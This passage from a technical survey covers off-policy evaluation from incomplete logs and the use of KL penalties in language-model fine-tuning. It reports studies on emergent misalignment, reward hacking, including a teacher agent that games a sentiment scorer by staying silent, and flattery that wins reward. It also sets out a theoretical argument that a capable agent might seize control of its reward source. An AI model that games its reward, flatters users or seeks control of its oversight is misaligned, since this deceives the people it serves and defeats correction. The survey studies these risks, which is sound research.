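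Rambachan and colleagues did a similar calculation with personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. If they ignored hidden differences between applicants who got loans and those who didn't, a credit score looked more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for this gap to disappear, so that others could judge whether differences that large were plausible.

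Older sensitivity models limit how strongly hidden information influenced the decisions, rather than the outcomes. Rambachan and colleagues consider that influence hard to assess when judges, doctors or managers made the decisions, but they show how to translate several of these models into limits on Γ.

A related measurement can also narrow the range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of applicants who were refused a mortgage default on a credit card. Among people who got a mortgage, 95% either default on both the card and the mortgage or default on neither. If the same percentage held for the refused applicants, 5% to 15% of them would have defaulted on a mortgage. This range depends on an assumption that nobody can check, because the refused applicants never had a mortgage.

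### Judging a new policy from an incomplete log

Off-policy evaluation uses a log to estimate how a policy other than the one that produced it would perform. A common method weights each record by π/β, the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the logged one. If a new policy proposes to go twice as often as the cart does in every situation, each of the three collisions counts 2 × 20 = 40 times, and the estimated collision rate is 12%.

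Staying close to the log helps here because it keeps these weights stable. By a standard approximation, a weighted log of n episodes contains about as much information as n/(1 + χ²) unweighted ones, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. A divergence of 1 therefore leaves half the information. A divergence of 0.01 per step grows to 21,000 over 1,000 steps, at which point a log of 20,000 episodes would contain less information than one unweighted episode.

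#### Outcomes that take time

Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring*, combine the two kinds of weight. They estimate the probability that some event hasn't happened by time t, from records that may end earlier. An ordinary estimator treats the end of a record as the event itself, so it makes survival times look too short. Theirs gives each record that lasts beyond t the weight

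(π/β) · 1/G(t)

where G(t) is the probability that a record of that kind is still running at time t. A second version adds a model that predicts the outcome, which reduces the noise. Both versions assume that the end of a record is unrelated to the time of the event, given the recorded situation and action.

The researchers tested the estimators on data about how long Starbucks customers took to buy something after receiving an offer. They artificially cut records short in a way that depended on customers' characteristics. The mean squared error was 216.7 for ordinary weighting, 11.8 for the corrected version and 10.7 for the version with the added model. The correction removed nearly all the bias but raised the variance, from 3.1 to 10.5 in the version without the added model.

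This noise is a serious problem for rare failures. According to the paper's variance formula, a million records, half of them cut short before time t, give a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points when nearly everything survives. That error is 1,000 times as large as a failure rate of one in a million. Weighting the observed failures, as in the cart example, is much less noisy, but it requires a log that contains some failures.

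#### Dropout that depends on the outcome

Sometimes a record ends because of what was about to happen, and the log doesn't show the reason. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a shadow variable. This is a variable that helps predict the outcome but, once the outcome and the rest of the situation are known, is unrelated to whether the record ends.

For the cart, the shadow variable might be a sensor that detects slippery roads, if the operator can't see its readings and reacts only to collisions that are about to happen. Suppose the 1,000 crossings divide like this:

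| Road | Safe | Collision | Takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 480 | 1 | 19 | 500 |
| Slippery | 460 | 2 | 38 | 500 |

Let each safe crossing have a weight of a and each collision a weight of b. On each kind of road, the weighted crossings must add up to 500:

480a + b = 500

460a + 2b = 500

The solution is a = 1 and b = 20, which means the operator never interrupted a safe crossing and missed one collision in 20. The unaided collision rate is therefore 6%. The developer gets the same answer as before without knowing what the operator saw.

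However, the result is fragile. If one of the dry-road takeovers had instead been a collision, the solution would be a = 0, which is impossible because no weight can be below 1. The method therefore needs a much larger log. It also fails if operators are more alert on slippery roads for other reasons, such as rain on the screen.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, repeating each experiment 250 times. When they ignored the dropout, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 90% of experiments with 500 records but only 82% with 1,000, because the larger log made the intervals narrower around the wrong value. With the correction, the intervals contained the true value in about 98% of experiments with 500 records and 94% with 1,000.

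They also took 4,490 complete records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and artificially cut some of the records short. More alert patients were more likely to drop out, so the remaining ones looked sicker. The shadow variable was an earlier measurement of alertness. On a score where higher means healthier, the value of the doctors' usual treatment was 1.075 in the complete records. Ignoring the dropout lowered the estimate to 0.504, and the correction raised it to 0.988. The corrected estimate's interval ran from about 0 to 2, so the repeated simulations are better evidence that the correction works. On the original records, where nobody knows why patients dropped out, the correction moved the estimate only from 2.356 to 2.377.

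#### Outcomes that nobody wrote down

In other logs, the episode continues but some of its outcomes are missing. A patient who feels worse may skip a questionnaire, for example, although the hospital still records later test results. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the next recorded situation as the shadow variable. They look for a bridge function b that satisfies

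E[ b(s, a, s′) | r, s, a ] = r

where s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next situation. In other words, b assigns a score to what happened next, and the average score equals the reward that led to it.

Suppose the cart's collision sensor sometimes fails to report. A moment later, the cart is standing still 90% of the time after a collision and 10% of the time after a safe crossing. If we score "standing still" as 1.125 and "moving" as −0.125, the average is 1 after a collision and 0 after a safe crossing. If the cart stood still after 20% of the crossings without a sensor report, the average score is 0.125, so 12.5% of those crossings ended in a collision.

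This works only if the sensor's failure doesn't affect what the cart does next. A takeover does affect what the cart does next, so a developer can't use this method to correct for takeovers. What happens next must also carry enough information about the outcome. If the cart stood still equally often after collisions and safe crossings, no bridge function would exist. Finally, every kind of outcome must have some chance of being in the log.

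Wei and colleagues tested the method on records of 13,943 sepsis patients, hiding between 20% and 80% of the rewards. Its estimates had the lowest bias at every level of missing data and stayed close to the estimate from complete records, while the other methods' errors grew as more rewards went missing. They acknowledge that hidden factors affecting which rewards go missing could still bias the result, and they leave a sensitivity analysis for future work.

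### Asking a simulator or an expert

When no method can recover the missing outcomes from the log, a developer can try to reconstruct them case by case. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports simulations of what would have happened if a trained operator hadn't taken control. Waymo acknowledges that the simulations can't establish the outcome, because collisions often depend on unusual behavior by other road users. Some of the simulated collisions might never have happened. Waymo suggests giving each case a probability instead of a single outcome.

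Experts can supply such probabilities too. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients in intensive care after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, in many cases because doctors had withdrawn life support. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery if treatment had continued.

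A model trained to treat all these patients as unable to recover would mainly learn when doctors give up. Weighting is also hard to justify, because the doctors based their decisions on the same kind of prognosis the model is supposed to make, and perhaps on bedside observations they never recorded. The expert estimates revealed a problem that ordinary tests miss, which is that models about equally good at ranking patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for the others. Bringing a model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes.

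If experts reviewed the cart's 57 takeovers and judged that, on average, a takeover had a 50% chance of having prevented a collision, the estimated collision rate would be (3 + 28.5)/1,000, or about 3.2%. That figure depends almost entirely on their judgment, so a careful developer would report it with the range of 0.3% to 6%.

### Which missing field rules out which method

A developer can tell which corrections are possible by looking at what the log leaves out. The last row concerns the demonstrator's hidden information, and the causal graphs in the previous section provide a test for it.

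| Missing from the log | What this rules out | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Any sign of how many records someone deleted or interrupted | Every correction, including worst-case bounds | Finding the total elsewhere, such as in trip counts |
| What the operator reacted to | Censoring weights | Worst-case bounds, a limit on Γ, several operators or a shadow variable |
| Dangerous cases that nobody interrupted | All weighting for those cases | Worst-case bounds, simulation or expert estimates |
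| Which operator was on duty | Narrowing the range by comparing operators | Worst-case bounds or a limit on Γ |
| A variable that predicts the outcome but not the interruption | Shadow-variable methods | Censoring weights if the log records the cue, otherwise bounds |
| What happened after an unreported outcome | The bridge function | Censoring weights, if the log shows why the outcome is missing |
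| The action that the policy proposed before a takeover | Weighting the log to evaluate a different policy | Estimating how the logged policy would have done alone |
| What the demonstrator acted on | Reliable π/β weights for a new policy | Sensitivity analysis, or an instrument if one exists |

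## The KL penalty to a reference model in language-model fine-tuning

Nobody can make these corrections for the text used to train a large language model, because nobody recorded how many posts forum moderators deleted or what each writer knew. Developers instead start from a model trained on the uncorrected text and try to limit how much later training changes it, usually by penalizing its KL divergence from a fixed reference model.

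### The objective and its solution

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reference is often the model that developers get from supervised fine-tuning, which is behavior cloning on example answers. A reward r(y) then scores each answer y to a prompt, and training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Researchers in this area use β for the strength of the penalty, so in this section it is a number and not a behavior policy. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over answers:

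Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise this sum. Its derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains this derivation. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered a formula that control theorists had published by 2007.

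Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference. This limit is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. The reference model gives sound advice 90% of the time and suggests calling a plumber in nearly all other cases. One time in a million, it recommends a dangerous mixture of chemicals. The scoring program rewards confident, complete answers, so it gives the sound advice 1 point, the plumber suggestion 0.5 and the dangerous mixture 2.

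| β | Sound advice | Plumber | Dangerous mixture | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1 | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.0003% | 0.009 nats |
| 0.2 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.016% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.1 | 97.5% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 0.32 nats |
| 0.07 | 36.0% | 0.003% | 64.0% | 8.2 nats |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | Almost 0 | 99.8% | 13.8 nats |

The dangerous answer takes over suddenly as β falls, because halving β squares the factor e^(r/β) that weights each answer's reference probability. It becomes more likely than the sound advice when β drops below the difference in their rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. Here the rewards differ by 1 and the reference model makes the sound advice 900,000 times as likely, so the threshold is 1/ln(900,000), or 0.073. Making the dangerous answer a thousand times rarer would lower the threshold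 only to 0.049.

The formula is more reassuring when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference with its wrong answers removed, which is what cloning a filtered log produces. If the reference is correct with probability m, the best policy makes no answer more than 1/m times as likely as it was under the reference, however small β is. But training may not find this policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network often can't represent it exactly, and that a small β then pushes the network toward repeating a few correct answers. If β is exactly zero, the objective no longer includes the reference.

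### What the reference model stands for

The reference model is a learned approximation of human text, which is an incomplete record of what people wrote and knew. Publishers reject manuscripts, moderators delete abusive posts, developers discard pages and answers that fail their checks, and writers leave out much of what they know. All three problems with logs therefore affect the reference model, as do any errors it made in learning from the text. As with any imitation, the q in the bounds on p is the model's rate of bad events, not the writers'.

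A penalty toward the reference model preserves both its faults and its good traits. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that the best policy keeps the reference's proportions among answers with equal reward. If the reference invents the year in 20% of its answers about when a bridge opened, and the scoring program can't check years, the best policy will also invent the year in 20% of its answers, at any β. The penalty can also protect good traits that the reward doesn't measure. *CARE-RFT* (2026) credits it with preserving factuality and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

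The KL penalty protects a good habit less if the reference model shows it only some of the time. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that KL(π‖π_ref) penalizes answers that are unlikely under the reference, but not the loss of valid answers. If the reference adds a safety warning to 10% of its answers about medication, a policy that never adds one can be as little as 0.105 nats away. If the reference refuses a certain kind of request half the time, a policy that always complies can be as little as 0.69 nats away.

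### Safety drift in ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless material can change a model's behavior on other subjects. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, then measured 15 aspects of behavior, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, stereotyping and stated acceptance of being shut down.

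Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions changed the results by 5 percentage points on average, and by as much as 26 points. Beneficial and harmful changes were about equally common. The researchers then added a KL penalty, repeated the training for two of the models, and compared 112 detailed results with those of the original models.

| β | Average change | Clearly shifted | Equivalent to the original, within 5 points | Inconclusive |
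|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The penalty clearly reduced drift, but Elcock and colleagues say that it pulls the model back toward the baseline whether the change was harmful or beneficial. For example, a developer whose starting model refuses too little would lose some of any improvement from training. Even the strongest penalty left almost half the comparisons inconclusive, and a margin of 5 points is far too coarse for rare events.

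Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with rewards for correct solutions, changed behavior by only 1.5 points on average. These runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.005. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning without the penalty, so the experiment can't show how much of the stability came from it. They also ran each combination of model, method and task only once.

A theorem in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) suggests another reason for the stability. Under the penalized objective, the covariance between safety and success at the task limits the change in average safety. If the two are independent, average safety doesn't change. Solving an equation correctly probably has little to do with refusing a request for a weapon, so the covariance should be small. In the drain example, danger and reward go together, so the theorem does little to rule out a drop in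 safety.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers in each of four fields. Another model judged the trained model's answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field.

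| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions, without → with penalty | Misaligned answers in the same field, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment. It changed answers to questions outside the fine-tuning examples, even though it compared the two models only on those examples. Misalignment rates were still well above the original model's 0.08%.

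The KL penalty also blocked some harmless learning, because it discourages departures from the reference model whether or not they are harmful. In one task, the researchers changed the meanings of arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the versions with changed meanings, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0% to 1%.

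Results on other unfamiliar tasks were better. Accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In a small reinforcement-learning experiment with school mathematics, the penalty reduced accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. Kaczér and colleagues consider it an open question how much the penalty would impede real tasks.

The protection also appears fragile. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others in which a small amount of training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to generalize. Soligo and colleagues argue that this happens because general misalignment is a more stable solution than misalignment in one field and takes smaller changes to the model's parameters. If so, the penalty holds the model back from general misalignment while the data keep pushing it that way.

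The best defense in the comparison mixed 5% ordinary, well-behaved conversations into the training data and used no KL penalty. The conversations were chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did. This reduced general misalignment by about 94% and didn't interfere with the operator task, though it led to more incoherent answers than the KL penalty did.

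All these figures should be read with some caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. In its experiments, differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

### Penalizing a few tokens, or only at first

If a penalty on every token blocks useful learning, a developer can restrict it to the tokens that matter most for safety. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for these tokens by comparing a safety-trained model with its base model on harmful requests. They kept the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Raising the scores of these tokens in the base model reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking them raised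 it to 41.5%, while doing the same to random tokens made little difference.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, using 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. They added the components of their method one at a time and tested each version on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Accuracy at classifying news |
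|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 83.2% |
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| KL penalty on all tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| KL penalty on the 50 safety tokens only | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| More weight on the most important of these | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Reference partly ignores the user's request | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| This correction fades later in the answer | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens helped only slightly. Changing the reference model's input helped most. During training, the reference predicts each token from the harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, which makes it less likely to refuse. Penalizing divergence from its predictions therefore protects refusals only weakly. The new method mixes in predictions that the reference makes without the request in its input.

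The results varied by task. When the ordinary examples were mathematics problems, 29.5% of the harmful requests still succeeded. The method mainly protects the wording of refusals, so it may do little against harm that doesn't involve refusing, such as a subtle error in a medical answer.

Another option is to apply the penalty only early in training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied how a model can pick up a hidden trait from another model's output. They told a teacher model to prefer a certain animal, had it solve math problems, and removed solutions that mentioned the animal or had wrong answers. Student models trained on the remaining solutions still became more likely to name that animal as their favorite.

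Across five student models, ordinary training raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points and math accuracy by an average of 23.0 points. A penalty that was strong for the first third of training and then faded to zero reduced these increases to 0.9 and 22.2 points. Applying the penalty late worked less well.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that the defense against emergent misalignment is fragile, since here the trait stayed weak even as the penalty faded. But the traits and the training data differed, and nobody has tested both schedules on both problems. A penalty that ends at zero also does not limit how far the final model can be from the reference, so any claim of safety has to come from testing the final model.

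### Why some developers drop the penalty

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and they often learn from rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final number is correct. These rewards are harder to exploit than the scores of a learned reward model, which weakens one reason for the penalty. *CARE-RFT* explains that the penalty discourages the unfamiliar reasoning that training is supposed to develop, because it grows without limit as the reference model's probability for a token approaches zero. Training without the penalty led to larger gains in mathematics.

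In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of dropping the penalty when training a model that reads both images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on visual mathematics for most of the training, but its performance later began to fall. It also did worse on general tests and was less stable. The researchers instead weakened the penalty for correct answers to questions that the model usually gets wrong.

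In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) keep a very small KL penalty, with β = 0.0001. They think the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to models that haven't been through supervised fine-tuning, whereas theirs could already reason coherently. The penalty helped keep the model's answers varied and its training stable. But rewards were at most 1, and one more point of reward offsets 10,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty is too weak to support a safety claim.

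### What the program actually enforces

A program can't add up the KL divergence over every possible answer, so it estimates the divergence from sampled ones. Mistakes at this step can mean that training enforces something other than the intended objective. For each sampled token, let w be the reference's probability for it divided by the policy's. Two common estimators are

K1 = −ln w

K3 = w − 1 − ln w

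Both estimators are correct on average, and K3 usually varies less. However, training uses the gradient, which also depends on where the program uses the estimate. The program can subtract the estimate from the sampled answer's reward or add it to the loss, which it differentiates directly. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares the four combinations of estimator and placement, first mathematically and then by training two models on mathematics problems.

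| Estimator and place | What training enforces on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) over the whole answer | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | A distorted version of the penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | KL(π_ref‖π), token by token | Stable, with lower scores |

Using K1 in the loss does not keep the policy close to the reference model, because its average gradient is Σ π·∇ln π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0. A developer can therefore set β to 0.1 and see a correct KL figure even though the penalty isn't working.

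GRPO, a popular training algorithm, includes the K3 estimate of the KL divergence in its loss, as did *Scaling Up RL* and the reinforcement-learning runs of Elcock and colleagues. The gradient of this term controls the divergence in the weaker direction, which gives much less protection against rare events.

Researchers disagree about what to use instead. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, one model scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, with β at 0.05. *EMA Policy Gradient* recommends a penalty on each token for long reasoning, because it found that a penalty on the whole answer didn't help when rewards were reliable. It also corrects the gradient differently, calculating the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and estimating the rest. Both papers judge the methods mainly by test scores, not by safety.

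### Why a reset reference no longer limits the distance

In the NVIDIA project, the penalty increasingly dominated training as the model moved away from its reference, and learning slowed. The researchers responded by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarting the optimizer. They did this several times over eight training runs, usually when test scores fell or stopped improving. *ARMOR* similarly describes resetting the reference to the current best model. *EMA Policy Gradient* moves the reference continuously by averaging its parameters with the policy's, which raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 50.8% to 53.9%.

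Resets help the model to keep learning because they remove the limit on its distance from the original. Suppose each round of training finds the best policy for the same rewards and β, and that policy becomes the next reference. Every round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again, so after K rounds

π_K(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(K·r(y)/β)

This is the policy that a single round would produce with β divided by K. In the drain example, one round with β at 1 leaves the dangerous answer at about 3 in a million. After 20 such rounds, its probability is 99.8%. No round moves the policy more than 0.13 nats from its current reference, and the 20 distances add up to about half a nat, but the final policy is 13.8 nats from the original.

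The same arithmetic would apply to robots like those of Lu and colleagues, whose training changes the random noise behind their movements. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction, and each round shifts its average by the same vector v. Each round then moves the noise |v|²/2 nats from the latest reference, but after K rounds it is K²·|v|²/2 nats from the original. Ten rounds of 0.1 nats each therefore move the noise 10 nats from the original, not 1.

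A continuously moving reference has the same weakness. The analysis in *EMA Policy Gradient* implies that if the reward keeps pushing in one direction, the gap between the policy and its reference settles at a constant size while both keep moving. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves. To use the bounds on p, a developer must keep a copy of the original model and measure the final policy's divergence from it, using answers sampled from the final policy.

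## How reward optimization uses the divergence it is allowed

Even a correctly measured divergence shows only how far a policy has moved from its reference. The direction of that movement depends on the proxy reward, the measurable score that developers optimize in place of what they want. If the proxy overrates some kind of behavior, training will tend to move the policy toward it, especially when getting there takes little divergence.

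### Cheap departures come first

Suppose a company trains a model for support chats of 50 replies, using a scoring program that rewards replies customers seem to like and limiting KL divergence from the reference model to 10 nats per chat. To solve problems better, the model must always give a kind of reply that the reference model gives half the time. Each such reply adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the limit allows only 14 of them. The reference model starts flattering the customer in one chat in 3,000, but then continues 99% of the time, because flattery in the text so far makes more flattery likely. Starting adds 8 nats and each further reply adds 0.01, so 50 flattering replies add about 8.5 nats. If both kinds of reply earn the same score, the best-scoring policy within the limit flatters the customer in every reply.

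Random changes, such as swapping words for rarer synonyms, also increase divergence, but they don't raise the reward, so optimization doesn't select for them. A divergence limit that would keep random drift harmless can therefore be far too loose for an optimized policy.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models (the kind behind many image generators), uses the formula for the best KL-penalized policy to show that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference, their relative probability under that policy depends only on their proxy rewards. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 makes the higher-scoring output e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If the proxy reward ranks the two wrongly, the policy favors the worse one.

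A penalty can't correct such a mistake, because it contains no information about which answers are good. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a version of this for a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects answers. The verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The training record looks the same whichever accepted answers are wrong, so a change that removes wrong answers in one case removes correct answers in another. No method that uses only this record, including regularization, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The paper's proposed correction requires someone to audit some of the accepted answers.

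### Early measurements of overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves further from its starting point. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized policies against the proxies. The large model's score, which they call the gold reward, first rose with KL divergence and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the change in gold reward with

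d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling

d·(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. By these formulas, the whole gain is gone at 4 times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n sampling, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

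In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It worked like stopping training earlier, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare different methods, because a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior.

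*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Policies with small KL budgets relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

More preference data makes the proxy more accurate, but the budget it can support grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

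σ·√(2·min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

where K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, divergence beyond 8.7 nats can't raise this limit. Ten times as much data raises that figure to 11 nats and the largest possible gain by only 12%.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. But the formula predicts average quality, so it can't show whether a budget is small enough to prevent rare disasters from becoming more common.

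### Why a careful imitator permits simple misbehavior

Departures that use little of the allowed divergence can exist even if no demonstrator ever made them. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator. A model whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler models start with more weight. Like the imitator that asks for help, this one updates the weights by Bayes' rule, but it predicts by averaging over all the models. In a new situation, it still assigns some probability to the demonstrator doing something new, and that probability falls especially slowly for simple behavior.

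The theorem concerns the moment when some event happens for the first time. It says that a policy then exists that earns nearly the maximum reward and has little KL divergence from the imitator, however safe the demonstrator was. The proof constructs one:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with nearly the maximum reward.
2. Take any model of the demonstrator and alter it, so that it behaves as before until the event happens and then follows the high-reward policy.
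3. Count the extra bits this takes, Δ. They have to describe the reward function, the event, the search, and a number that sets how much reward the search should aim for. The altered model's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. Until the event happens, both models make the same predictions, so no observation changes the ratio between their weights.
5. Once it happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight predicts the high-reward policy. The divergence of that policy from the imitator is therefore at most Δ·ln 2 nats.

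This limit applies to all of the agent's remaining actions, however many there are. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the total divergence is at most 69 nats. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action, which would look like near-perfect imitation.

The theorem is alarming only if pursuing near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be for a very capable agent, because the surest way to keep receiving the maximum may be to take control of whatever assigns the reward. Such an agent could behave normally until something simple and unprecedented happened, and then start pursuing near-maximal reward.

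More demonstrations hardly help. The amount of data doesn't appear in the limit and matters only because, once the simplest events have occurred, the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of time. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

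### The teacher that stopped talking

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model that hadn't been fine-tuned, played the student and also served as the reference. After each student reply, another program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

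The usual per-token penalty didn't work well here because either the agent found a strategy whose high reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never improved. The researchers therefore built a network that couldn't exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. They ran it three times with a budget of 20 nats and four times with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

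The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing, because a student tends to stay silent when the teacher does, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Starting to send empty messages used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing to send them used almost none. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the episode. A limit of 10 nats was too low for that switch, and the agent stayed silent less reliably.

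GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then judged pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference or 10-nat agent | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference or 20-nat agent | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat or 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Making conversations longer with the same total budget lowered the average divergence per token but didn't weaken the effect. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

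Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the human writers even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model trained to imitate them. Their estimate is plausible, but nobody counted such conversations in the training data.

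The experiment supports only part of the theory. An optimizer steered an imitator into simple behavior that people would rarely show, but this doesn't establish that near-optimal policies are simple in general, since silence would be simple whatever the reward was. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction, is unrealistic and that their models were too weak to test the theorem directly. They argue that a problem with unlimited careful reasoning should still worry people who build increasingly careful learners.

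### When reward errors have heavy tails

Like simple behavior, exploiting extremely rare scoring errors can require little divergence if the errors are large enough, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

One analysis treats the proxy reward as true usefulness plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential function. In that case, as with heavy-tailed damage, no KL limit above zero caps the average reward. A policy can reach any average reward within that limit by very rarely choosing answers with huge errors and otherwise copying the reference policy.

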